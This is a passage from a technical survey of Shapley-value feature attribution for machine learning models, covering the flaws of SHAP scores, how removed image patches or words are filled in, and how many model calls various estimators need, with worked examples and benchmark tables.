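| prize | yes | 0 | 0.17 |
| password | yes | −0.21 | 0.67 |
| unsubscribe | no | 0.08 | 0 |

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) counts how often such cases occur by checking all 16 inputs to each of the 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. The right-hand column below follows from those counts.

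| Fault | Functions with at least one case | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75% |
| an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| a relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score and a relevant one has zero | 3.96% | 0.5% |
| an irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.90% | 0.2% |

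The worst faults are therefore rare for any given input. Most of these functions are also arbitrary lists of outputs that look nothing like a trained model, so the percentages can't be applied to real classifiers. But the problem isn't limited to four features, since *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that such functions exist for arbitrarily many variables. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with two real-valued features whose output can't jump when the input changes slightly. The relevant feature gets a score of 0 and the irrelevant one gets 0.5.

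*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that a score of zero for a crucial feature would mislead people, whatever the score was meant to measure. This is its reply to the obvious defence that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. It adds that Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who promoted these scores in 2010, had promised that any feature with no influence on the prediction would score zero.

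The defence works better for "unsubscribe" than for "free". The dummy axiom gives zero only to a feature that never changes the value function, and "unsubscribe" does change it, because adding the word to a flagged message removes the flag. Its score of 0.08 correctly describes the filter's average behaviour, although it is irrelevant to why this message got through. The zero for "free" is also a correct average, but most readers would think the filter ignores the word. Cancellation like this can happen with a fixed filler too, so it also affects images and text.

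### Changing the value function

Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function and keep Shapley's formula. They set v(S) to 1 if keeping the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. For regression, the output only has to stay within a chosen distance of the original. A feature then gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the spam filter, a mask guarantees the output if it keeps "password" and at least one of "free" and "prize". This has the same structure as the beetle with two mutations, so the scores are 2/3 for "password", 1/6 each for "free" and "prize", and 0 for "unsubscribe".

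The guarantee is hard to check. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the new value functions are at least as hard to compute as the old ones. For complex models, nuSHAP, the software that Létoffé and colleagues use, checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so a feature it labels irrelevant may still be relevant for an input outside the sample.

Researchers compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They scored the overlap from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to the highest ranks. The average score ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across the tabular datasets and was 0.0 on MNIST. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools, which is fair for MNIST but not for the dataset that scored 0.84. Even the MNIST score is hard to interpret, because each image has 784 pixels and two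 heat maps that look alike can easily have different pixels in their top five. The comparison also can't show which tool is right unless we already accept logical relevance as the standard.

The repair, a value function based on guarantees, may be too strict for photographs. Image classifiers are so sensitive that some way of filling in the removed patches will often change the prediction, even when most patches are kept. If only the complete image guarantees the prediction, v(S) is 0 for every other mask and all patches get the same score. The function also treats a mask that preserves the prediction in 99% of cases the same as one that never does. It is much better suited to small classifiers where a guarantee is worth having, such as a loan-approval rule, than to large vision models.

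### Interpretable models instead

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on explanations of black boxes, meaning models too complicated for people to follow, for decisions that seriously affect people. She would instead build models that people can understand directly. She argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm to society. An explanation that matched a black box on every input would be a copy of the model. Any simpler explanation has to be wrong on some inputs, and its reader usually can't tell which ones.

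*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that machine learning developed for low-stakes tasks, such as online advertising and classifying images on the internet, where a few errors hardly matter. In high-stakes decisions, even one false positive may be too many. According to the paper, it is unclear whether such decisions ever need a black box, and most people don't even try to build an interpretable model.

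This argument is strong for tabular data such as loan applications. A bank can train a short list of rules or a small scoring system, compare its accuracy with the black box's, and use attribution scores only if the simpler model is clearly less accurate. The argument is harder to apply to images and text. Rudin includes computer vision among her examples, but none of the leading image and language models of 2026 is interpretable in her sense. A hospital that wants a model to read X-rays together with clinical notes can't use a list of rules about pixels instead. Researchers are working on substitutes, for example in the 2026 paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

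People go on computing attribution scores for large models because they have no substitute, but that doesn't make the scores more accurate. A hospital could accept Rudin's whole argument and still use a black-box model, provided it relied on tests of the model's accuracy on its own patients and treated the heat map as a hint about where to look for errors. It could also conclude that a model nobody can explain reliably shouldn't make that decision.

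## What replaces a removed part of the input

SHAP and LIME both need the model's output for inputs with parts missing, but most models can't accept such an input. An image classifier expects a complete grid of pixels, so something has to fill the space left by a removed patch. The racket example avoided this problem by listing the outputs. In a real explanation, the outputs depend on the filler, and neither Shapley's axioms nor a well-fitted surrogate can show which filler is right.

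Suppose an image-editing program fills the hole with whatever looks natural. It finds a player on a tennis court and paints in something that looks a bit like a racket, so the gain for the word and the court rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Or suppose a black square covers the racket and confuses the model so much that it gains only the 0.2 it gets from the word alone. If all other outputs stay the same, the Shapley values are:

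| What covers the racket | Gain for word and court | Word | Racket patch | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the original example | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| painted infill | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| black square | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

These scores have no estimation error. For the same model and photograph, the racket patch gets the same score as the court in one explanation and ten times the court's score in another.

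### Ways to fill the hole

Covert and colleagues list 14 ways of removing features among the methods they compare. The simplest is a fixed filler:

v(S) = f(x_S, r)

Here f is the model, x_S is the part of the input that the mask keeps, and r fills in the rest. For images, r is usually black, grey or an average colour, and for text it is often a [MASK] or padding token. A fixed filler takes little compute, since each mask needs only one run of the model. But masking a part of the input that already matches the filler never changes the output, so that part scores zero. With a black filler, for example, a black umbrella would score zero even if the model recognised it.

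Some fillers leave behind part of the information they are meant to remove. Covert and colleagues require that the output for a mask not depend on the removed values. Blur doesn't meet this requirement, because large, smooth objects such as mountains remain visible. LIME's image software has the same fault by default, because it fills each removed superpixel with that superpixel's average colour. A superpixel of plain green court, for example, looks much the same after removal.

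Another option is to draw the missing values from other inputs in a dataset and average the model's outputs. The marginal version draws them without regard to what the mask keeps:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional version averages only over inputs that agree with the original on the kept part:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

For the racket photograph, the marginal version would paste the same region of many other photographs over the racket, whatever they showed. The conditional version would use only regions that could belong in this picture. The two versions agree when the parts of the input are independent, because the kept part then carries no information about the removed part. Otherwise they lead to different Shapley values, as Sarpong and Commey note. Neighbouring image patches and the words of a sentence are far from independent.

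Covert and colleagues argue that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. If the model outputs the correct probability of a label given the whole input, the conditional average is that label's probability given only the kept part, which is a natural meaning for "the output when only these units are present".

The conditional distribution is usually unknown and has to be approximated, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out. Using the data directly doesn't work well. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows this with an extreme case in which every value in an input is unique in the dataset, so no other input matches it on any feature. Whichever feature comes first in an order then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the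 same score. Photographs are like this, since hardly any two contain a patch with exactly the same pixels. Sundararajan and Najmi also tried counting near matches, but the scores then depended on how near a match had to be, and they saw no clear way to choose that threshold.

For images, the conditional version needs a second model. A generative model can fill in the missing region many times, and averaging the original model's outputs over the filled-in images approximates the conditional formula. Another option is to train a surrogate network to predict the original model's output from masked inputs. With either method, the second model's errors affect the explanation. For instance, a generator trained mostly on healthy scans might fill every missing region with healthy tissue.

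### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula but approximated it with the marginal one by assuming that features are independent. According to Covert and colleagues, the marginal formula is the default in the SHAP software. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal formula.

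Their example is a model with two inputs that ignores one of them, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are always equal. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the inputs. The conditional formula gives each input 0.25, because knowing either one is enough to know the output. The marginal formula gives 0.5 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. Similarly, if a classifier looked only at rackets, and rackets appeared only on courts, conditional scores would credit the court as well.

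Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal formula by distinguishing an object's features from the numbers given to the model. Changing a number in the input doesn't change the object, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution. For this reason many researchers call the marginal formula "interventional". *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the word differently, for a filler that follows the causal structure of the data, so fixing one feature can change the others.

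Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a model that predicts the progression of diabetes. It used only three of its ten features, yet the conditional scores of the seven unused ones weren't zero. They worry that in a fairness audit, an explanation could suggest that a model uses a protected feature when it doesn't. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this, for the same reason that it allowed "unsubscribe" to get a score in the spam filter. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of value functions makes the uniqueness of Shapley values meaningless. That goes a little far, because the values are still unique once v is fixed, but the variety does mean that the axioms alone can't justify any particular heat map. Their own proposal uses a fixed filler and has its own uniqueness theorem, but someone still has to choose the filler.

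The main objection to the marginal formula is that it requires running the model on inputs that could never occur, such as a photo of a court with a square from a kitchen photo in the middle. Frye and colleagues make this argument and call such inputs impossible data points, according to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output on such inputs has little practical relevance because the model was not trained on anything like them.

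*InstaSHAP* (2025) adds that fixed and marginal fillers overemphasise the algebraic structure of the model. In the two-input example, the models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 give identical outputs on all real data because the inputs are always equal. The marginal formula still gives the two inputs different scores in each model: 0.5 and 0 for x₁, 0 and 0.5 for x₂, and 0.25 each for (x₁ + x₂)/2. The conditional formula gives 0.25 each for all three. An engineer needs the marginal scores to find out which input the model reads, but they don't help someone who only cares how the model behaves on real data.

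Kumar and colleagues see the dispute as evidence against Shapley values because both formulas have serious problems. Chen and colleagues reply that the choice depends on the purpose, since marginal scores are "true to the model" and conditional scores are "true to the data".

They support this with two experiments on tabular data. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, and replaced up to ten of the top features with their averages. Using the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much more than using the conditional one. This is weak evidence because the model was linear. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score equals the change in output from replacing that feature with its average, so the marginal ranking was bound to lower the predicted risk more.

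The second experiment used gene activity in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso, which tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and none to the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did because they spread credit across each correlated group. Another solution was to keep the marginal scores but fit a different model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

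Most people who compute heat maps want to debug a model, and for them Chen and colleagues recommend explanations that are true to the model. This advice is hard to follow with images. A marginal filler tests the model itself, but on collages instead of the photographs these users care about. A conditional filler keeps the images realistic but may assign importance to a region that the model never uses. How much this matters depends on how badly the model reacts to unrealistic inputs, which researchers can measure.

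### How image models react to missing regions

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed parts of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and mainly compared two classifiers of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides filters across the image and needs a complete grid, so they blacked out the removed patches. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into a token. For this model they dropped the tokens for the removed patches, and the rest of the network received only the remaining tokens, each still labelled with its position.

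When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of each photograph at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the model seems to have been classifying the mask. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least prominent patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was missing, most of the new predictions were unrelated to the picture. ViT-S usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

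This missing-region bias was similar whether the filler was the average colour, a random colour or random noise. Blur reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what many of the fully blurred photographs showed. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples of images that ResNet-50 misclassifies when parts are masked, but that vision transformers classify correctly when they drop the tokens for those parts.

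Jain and colleagues used LIME to explain each prediction with eight filler colours, including black, white and red, and measured how much the highest-scoring patches overlapped between colours. For ResNet-50, the overlap was hardly better than between random explanations, so changing the filler from black to white gave an almost unrelated heat map. For ViT-S, the explanations didn't depend on the colour, but dropping tokens uses no colour, so this isn't evidence that the explanations were right.

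Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 MS-COCO photographs and checked whether the models still detected the other objects. ResNet-50's predictions changed more than ViT-S's. If a model no longer detects a surfboard after the surfer is removed, it may have relied on the surfer, or the black rectangle left in the surfer's place may have affected the prediction. With ResNet-50, it is hard to tell which. The same problem affects tests that evaluate an explanation by removing the patches it ranks highest.

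Dropping tokens accounts for only part of the difference. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches instead, ViT-S was still much less biased than ResNet-50, although dropping the tokens worked better. ResNet-50 also became far less biased when they retrained it on images with half the patches removed. But the retrained network is a different model, so its explanations may not apply to the one already in use. Developers who expect to need explanations could train on masked images from the start.

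Dropping tokens requires access to the inside of the model, which users of a commercial service don't have. It also has to happen before the model mixes information between patches. In many vision-language models, an encoder processes the whole image before passing it to the language model, so dropping the racket's tokens after that step would leave traces of the racket in the others. Setting the pixels to zero, as Parcalabescu and Frank did, leaves no such traces, but it brings back the problem of the filler.

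These experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how strongly a large vision-language model reacts to black patches. If a model keeps its original answer after a removal, that is also imperfect evidence that the removal is neutral, because a model that always gave the same answer would score perfectly. But any model can behave differently on masked inputs than on real ones, so an explanation computed from masked inputs can mislead people about how the model behaves in use.

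### Removing words

Deleting a word from a text can add a claim that the writer never made. If a review says "the film was not dull", deleting "not" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning. Jain and colleagues say that removing words from a sentence is easy, in contrast to removing objects from images, but it is easy only in the sense that the model can still process the shortened sentence.

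If "not" is removed from "the film was not dull", putting a [MASK] token in its place leaves the meaning unspecified. A conditional filler would average over words that fit, such as "not", "very" and "rather", while a marginal filler would take words from other reviews and might produce "the film was Tuesday dull". These replacements could give "not" quite different scores, and the right one depends on what the reader wants to compare the original sentence with.

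[MASK] is a natural choice for models like BERT, which were trained to predict hidden words. Even for these models, a text with many [MASK] tokens can be unlike the training data, because BERT's training hid at most about 15% of the tokens, while many of the masks in SHAP and LIME remove half of a text or more. Models that write text one token at a time usually have no [MASK] token, so researchers have to delete words or use another placeholder. Removing larger units reduces the problem. When ContextCite deletes whole sentences from a long document, the remaining text is usually still normal, though it may refer to something that was deleted.

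### The choice of units

The choice of units changes the scores even when the filler works perfectly. In the racket example, we could treat the picture as a single unit or cut the court into two halves. We assume that either half gives the model all the evidence it gets from the court. We could also split the word "racket" into two tokens, as some language models would, and we assume that the model needs both to recognise the word. The model behaves the same way in every row below.

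| Units | Text, total score | Picture, total score | Text share |
|---|---|---|---|
| word, whole picture | 0.55 | 0.35 | 61% |
| word, racket patch, court | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% |
| word, racket patch, two halves of the court | 0.64 | 0.26 | 71% |
| two tokens, racket patch, court | 0.72 | 0.18 | 80% |

Splitting the court lowers its total credit, just as adding a second mutation lowered the mutations' total in the beetle example. Splitting the word raises its total because both tokens are necessary and each gets credit separately. A finding that the model relied 80% on text would therefore partly reflect how it splits words. Treating whole words as units avoids this problem, and it also avoids fragments such as "rack", which has its own meaning.

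Images have no equally obvious unit. Superpixels follow the outlines of objects, so a grey superpixel in the shape of a racket still shows that a racket was there. They also don't line up with a transformer's tokens, so Jain and colleagues dropped every token that a removed superpixel touched, which removed slightly more of the image than intended.

The units also affect how well a filler works. Jain and colleagues found missing-region bias in ResNet-50 with superpixels and with patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide, but it was weaker for the very large patches. But large patches are harder for a generative model to fill because less of the surrounding picture remains to guide it. The model may fill tiny patches so accurately that removing any one of them changes nothing, and an object that determines the answer can then get low scores everywhere.

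## How many model calls an explanation needs

After choosing the units and the filler, we run the model on masked inputs. Exact Shapley values for d units generally take all 2^d model calls, because the output for every mask has a non-zero weight in the formula. Suppose we skip one of the eight masks in the racket example, the one that keeps the word and the racket patch, and guess 0.5 for its output when the true output is 0.8. The word's score drops from 0.6 to 0.55 and the racket patch's from 0.2 to 0.15. The court's score rises from 0.1 to 0.2, which wrongly ranks it above the racket patch.

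Knowing the structure of some models makes most of the calls unnecessary. For other models, people estimate the scores from a sample of masks.

### Models with a shortcut

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) studies which models allow a shortcut when v is the conditional average. It counts a method as fast if its running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the cube, instead of doubling with every added feature.

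For independent features, they proved that the Shapley values are fast to compute exactly when the model's average output is. One direction follows from efficiency, since the scores add up to the output minus the average output. For the other direction, take yes-or-no features and keep each one at its actual value with probability z/(1 + z), drawing it at random otherwise. The model's average output under this scheme, E_z, mixes masks of all sizes:

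(1 + z)^d × E_z = V_0 + z V_1 + z² V_2 + … + z^d V_d,

where V_k is the sum of v over all masks that keep k features. Computing E_z for d + 1 different values of z gives enough equations to find every V_k. Doing this once with a feature set to "yes" and once with it set to "no" provides everything that the feature's Shapley value requires.

Average outputs are fast to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. Logistic regression only converts a linear model's output into a probability, but Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing its Shapley values is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems. Computing Shapley values is also #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid units, which apply the same function to their outputs.

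Shapley values are much harder to compute with the conditional formula when features are not independent. If the distribution is a dataset, the problem is #P-hard even for models that return one of their features, although computing the average output takes only a single pass through the data. This also rules out a fast, exact conditional method for decision trees, which TreeSHAP had seemed to provide.

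*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to other fillers. In the table, "hard" means that a fast exact method would also give fast solutions to problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The results in the conditional column apply when the distribution is a dataset or something more complicated.

| Model | Fixed or marginal filler | Conditional filler |
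|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | fast | hard |
| Forests whose trees vote for a class | hard | hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | hard | hard |

The choice between marginal and conditional fillers therefore affects how much computation the scores require as well as what they mean. For decision trees, the marginal version of TreeSHAP is fast and exact.

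Replacing removed features with fixed values doesn't make exact Shapley values easy to compute for neural networks. Marzouk and colleagues prove this using a weighted vote. If three voters have 4, 4 and 1 votes and a motion needs 8 to pass, the third voter can never change the result, but if it needs 9, it can't pass without her. When there are many voters with large numbers of votes, nobody knows a fast way to tell whether a given voter can ever change the result. A small sigmoid network can imitate the vote, and the voter's Shapley value then exceeds a known threshold only if she can change the result, so a fast method for computing exact Shapley values would also solve the voting problem quickly.

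These are worst-case results about whole classes of models. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that exact values may still be practical to compute in some cases. According to *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025), they can be computed quickly for binarized networks, which use only two values internally, if width and sparsity are fixed. Fixing only the depth doesn't help. Large image and language models are wide, so this result is of little use for them. The hardness results also concern exact values, and an estimate may be good enough.

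### Sampling orders and sampling masks

The simplest estimator adds the units one at a time in random orders and averages the credit each unit gets. In the racket example, the single order T, R, B gives the word 0.2, the racket patch 0.6 and the court 0.1, which reverses the ranking of the top two. Across all six orders, the word's credit has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the typical error after n random orders is 0.3/√n. That is 0.03 after 100 orders and 0.015 after 400. With 196 patches, 100 orders need about 19,500 model calls.

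This method extracts little information from each model call. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) point out in *PolySHAP* that each output contributes to at most two scores, those of the unit just added and the unit added next. In KernelSHAP's regression, every output helps determine every score.

There are also different ways to choose the masks for the regression. The original KernelSHAP draws them in proportion to their weights. With 196 patches, about 17% of its draws keep either a single patch or all but one, although only 392 such masks exist. LeverageSHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, instead draws masks according to how strongly each one can influence the regression fit, and adjusts the weights to compensate. This makes every mask size equally likely, so those 392 masks account for only about 1% of the draws.

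Musco and Witter proved that LeverageSHAP can find a linear model that fits nearly as well as the best possible one, using a number of masks that grows only slightly faster than d. But even the best linear model can fit badly, and the worse it fits, the more the estimated scores depend on which masks were sampled. The newer estimators mostly try to reduce this misfit.

### Why pairing masks helps

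The complement of a mask keeps exactly the units that the mask removes. In paired sampling, each sampled mask comes with its complement. By 2021 researchers had found that this made KernelSHAP much more accurate, but they didn't know why. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain it by splitting v into two parts:

v_odd(S) = [ v(S) − v(complement of S) ] / 2

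v_even(S) = [ v(S) + v(complement of S) ] / 2

The model outputs 0.8 for the mask with the word and the racket patch, and 0 for its complement, the court alone. The even and odd parts are therefore both 0.4 for the first mask. For the complement, the even part is still 0.4 and the odd part is −0.4.

Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. In the formula for unit i, a mask that contains i has a positive weight, and its complement, which lacks i, has a negative weight of the same size. The formula can therefore pair them up:

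φ_i = Σ_S [ (|S| − 1)! (d − |S|)! / d! ] × [ v(S) − v(complement of S) ],

with the sum over all masks S that contain i. For the racket patch, this gives 1/3 × (0 − 0.6) + 1/6 × (0.8 − 0) + 1/6 × (0 − 0.2) + 1/3 × (0.9 − 0) = 0.2, as before. Raising the outputs for the court alone and for the word with the racket patch by 0.1 each would change the model's behaviour but none of the scores.

In an unpaired sample, the even part of each output acts as noise. If a sample contains both masks of a pair with equal weights, their squared errors in the regression add up to twice the squared error in the odd part plus twice that in the even part. The two fixed endpoints determine the line's even part, which is constant, so only the errors in the odd part affect the scores.

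Pairing also works for orders, because an order and its reverse pass through complementary masks. The order T, R, B and its reverse together give the word 0.55, the racket patch 0.3 and the court 0.05. The three possible pairs of orders give the word 0.55, 0.55 and 0.7, so the word ranks first every time. The typical error is 0.07, compared with 0.21 for two orders drawn independently.

The remaining error comes entirely from the interaction of all three units. A joint effect of two units goes to whichever arrives second, so averaging an order with its reverse splits the effect equally, as the Shapley value does. The three-unit effect of −0.3 goes to the last arrival, so the middle unit gets no share in either order.

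Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove a similar result for KernelSHAP. With paired masks, fitting a linear model gives exactly the same scores as fitting one that also has a term for every pair of units. For 196 patches, the linear model therefore accounts for all 19,110 pairs without needing those extra terms.

Pairing doesn't always help. If v has no even part, the output for a complement is the first output with its sign reversed, so the second call adds no information. Li, Yu and Low (2026) prove in *Adalina* that, for estimators that average outputs instead of fitting a regression, pairing reduces error if the product of the two outputs in a pair is positive on average. With regression, pairing was better on every dataset that Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues tested.

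### Using a better surrogate

The estimators look quite different, but Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many of them have the same main source of error. Each uses a surrogate h, openly or implicitly, and behaves roughly like this:

estimated score = h's exact score + average over sampled masks of [ weight × ( v(S) − h(S) ) ].

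The sampling error comes from the second term, so it is small if h is close to v. The surrogate must therefore approximate the model closely and be simple enough that its exact Shapley values can be computed quickly. Liu and colleagues' method, EASE, uses a first batch of calls to choose the surrogate and the masks to draw next. In their experiments, EASE had lower errors than existing estimators for the same number of calls.

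RegressionMSR, from 2025, uses gradient-boosted trees as h. It fits the trees to the sampled outputs, computes their exact Shapley values and adds the correction term. Without the correction, the scores are only the trees' Shapley values, which may never converge to the model's own however many masks are sampled.

PolySHAP keeps KernelSHAP's regression but adds terms for pairs or larger groups, then splits each group's coefficient equally among its members. It needs more masks than terms, so including every group of three among 196 patches, about 1.2 million groups, would take more than that many masks. The time to solve the regression also grows with the square of the number of terms, so adding every group of three is practical only for inputs with few units.

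OddSHAP, from Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, fits only terms that can affect the scores. In the Fourier form of v, these are the terms for groups with an odd number of units, which make up the odd part of v. OddSHAP fits trees to paired masks and uses ProxySPEX to find the odd groups with the largest coefficients. It then runs a regression on those groups and the single units. By default, the regression has one term for every ten calls, or 1,960 terms for 19,600 calls. With fewer than ten calls per unit, OddSHAP returns the trees' Shapley values without a correction.

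### How accurate the estimates are

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared the estimators on eight models with 14 to 101 units, explaining 30 predictions from each. The table shows mean squared errors, in multiples of 0.00001, for four of the models at about 100 calls per unit. The review model is the language model DistilBERT, the image model is a vision transformer, and the two models for tabular medical data are boosted trees.

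| Estimator | Film reviews, 14 tokens | Photographs, 16 patches | Tumour data, 30 features | Health survey, 79 features | Average rank, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 62 | 12 | 11 | 350 | 5.62 |
| LeverageSHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 62 | 3.25 |
| PolySHAP, up to triples | 8.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | not reported | 3.25 |
| Trees without correction | 36 | 4.6 | 42 | 70 | 5.00 |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 | 1.0 | 30 | 24 | 2.62 |
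| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 5.8 | 1.50 |

OddSHAP came first on four models and second on the other four, for an average rank of 1.50. All four wins were on tabular or synthetic data with at least 60 features. On the only two neural networks in the test, RegressionMSR had a lower mean error, though the medians were almost equal for the photographs. The average rank therefore does not show a clear advantage for OddSHAP on images or text.

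Results for tabular data may not carry over to images for another reason. One method in the benchmark, which assumes no interactions among five or more units, had the lowest error on the tumour data but about 40 times OddSHAP's error on the photographs. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues attribute this to interactions in large groups, which they found were active in the neural networks but mostly negligible in the tree models.

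The photographs were divided into a four-by-four grid of 16 patches, which gives 65,536 possible masks. That is few enough to compute the exact scores and measure each estimator's error. The 1,705 calls covered 2.6% of the masks. With 196 patches, computing a neural network's exact scores is infeasible, so nobody can measure the error directly. The models with more than 16 units were all tree models, for which TreeSHAP could compute the exact values.

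For 16 patches, even the simplest method was fairly accurate. Scores were typically off by about 0.011 with random orders and 0.004 with OddSHAP. If the scores add up to 1, the average score is about 0.06, so either method would usually identify a patch that scores far above the rest. OddSHAP's extra accuracy matters more for ranking patches with similar scores.

### What 196 patches cost

At a hundred calls per unit, a photograph with 196 patches needs 19,600 calls. At 0.1 seconds each, they take about 33 minutes, and explaining a thousand photographs takes more than three weeks. Running many masks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. OddSHAP's regression would add roughly 40 billion arithmetic operations, which a modern processor can do in seconds. However, the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of calls, so the regression becomes a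 problem for much larger samples.

Large vision-language models need more compute per call and often divide the image into more patches. LLaVA-1.5 uses images of 336 by 336 pixels in patches of 14 by 14, which gives 576 units in addition to the words. At one second per call, 57,600 calls (100 per patch) take 16 hours. A longer answer doesn't require more calls, because a single call can give the probability of every token in an answer that is already written.

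Parcalabescu and Frank used 2p + 1 masks for p units. That is only about two masks per unit, roughly enough to add the units in one order and then in reverse. In the racket example, such a pair of orders gives a text share of 61% or 78%, depending on the pair, while the exact share is 67%. Averaging over many examples cancels much of this error, but the share for a single example remains rough.

A mathematical guarantee is far more expensive. Li, Yu and Low give a bound that holds for any v whose outputs stay between −C and C. To keep the overall error below ε with probability 1 − δ, their estimator needs at most

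(4 d D C² / ε²) × ln(2/δ)

calls, where D is about 8.6 for 196 units, and the overall error is the square root of the summed squared errors. Subtracting 0.5 from a probability doesn't change the Shapley values, so C can be 0.5. An overall error of 0.1 with 95% probability then takes about 620,000 calls, or 17 hours at 0.1 seconds each. Spread evenly over the patches, this error would still be 0.007 per patch, while the average score is 0.005 if the scores add up to 1.

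The bound covers the worst possible v, and real models should need far fewer calls. It is mainly useful for showing how the number of calls grows. Doubling the number of units about doubles the calls needed for the same overall error, even though each added unit doubles the number of masks. Adalina, the algorithm that Li, Yu and Low propose, keeps this growth rate and lowers the error by adapting to the model as the outputs come in. Its memory use also grows only in proportion to d.

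Users can also estimate the error from the sample itself. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, draws masks for KernelSHAP without repeats and resamples them to get a standard error for each score. The method corrects for a flaw in ordinary resampling, which would still give a nonzero standard error after every mask had been drawn, when the scores are exact. Aanes tested it only on tabular data about life expectancy, but standard errors would make any heat map from sampled masks more useful. A user could see whether the gap between two patches' scores is larger than the estimation error, and stop making calls once it is.

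### Training a network to predict the scores

Someone who has to explain thousands of photographs can train a second network to predict the scores. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues introduced this approach in *FastSHAP* (2021), and Covert, Kim and Lee adapted it to vision transformers as ViT-Shapley in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022). This second network, called the explainer, scores every patch of a photograph in one pass.

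Training the explainer doesn't require exact Shapley values. At each step, the explainer outputs scores for a photograph, and the training procedure draws a few masks and compares the sums of the scores with v. The penalty is KernelSHAP's weighted squared error. Since the Shapley values minimise this error for every photograph, an explainer that reached the minimum on all of them would output the exact values. A few masks per photograph can be enough because the explainer applies what it learns from one photograph to similar ones.

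Training an explainer saves model calls only if a team needs enough explanations. If training takes ten million calls, that equals about 510 explanations at 19,600 calls each, and each explanation from the trained explainer then needs almost no further calls. A team that updates its model every week may never save calls overall, because the explainer describes the old model and needs more training after each update.

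The explainer also adds its own error. With sampled masks, a user who doubts an explanation can make more model calls until the scores settle, but running the explainer again only repeats the same output. The error is likely to be largest on photographs unlike the training set, which are often the ones people most want explained. Liu and colleagues' formula offers a partial remedy. The explainer's scores define a linear surrogate whose Shapley values are those same scores, so a few hundred ordinary model calls could supply the correction term. This removes the systematic error but brings back some sampling error.

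ViT-Shapley also trains a copy of the classifier to handle missing patches and uses the copy's outputs as v. As with the retrained ResNet-50, the scores then explain the copy, and may not explain the classifier in use.

### When more calls stop helping

All of these methods estimate the Shapley values of a given v, and their benchmarks measure the error in those estimates. Those benchmarks can't show that v was the right function to explain. In the earlier example, the racket patch had an exact score of 0.13 with painted infill and 0.33 with a black square. The gap of 0.20 is about 18 times the typical error of random orders on the 16-patch photographs, and even making every possible model call would not remove it.

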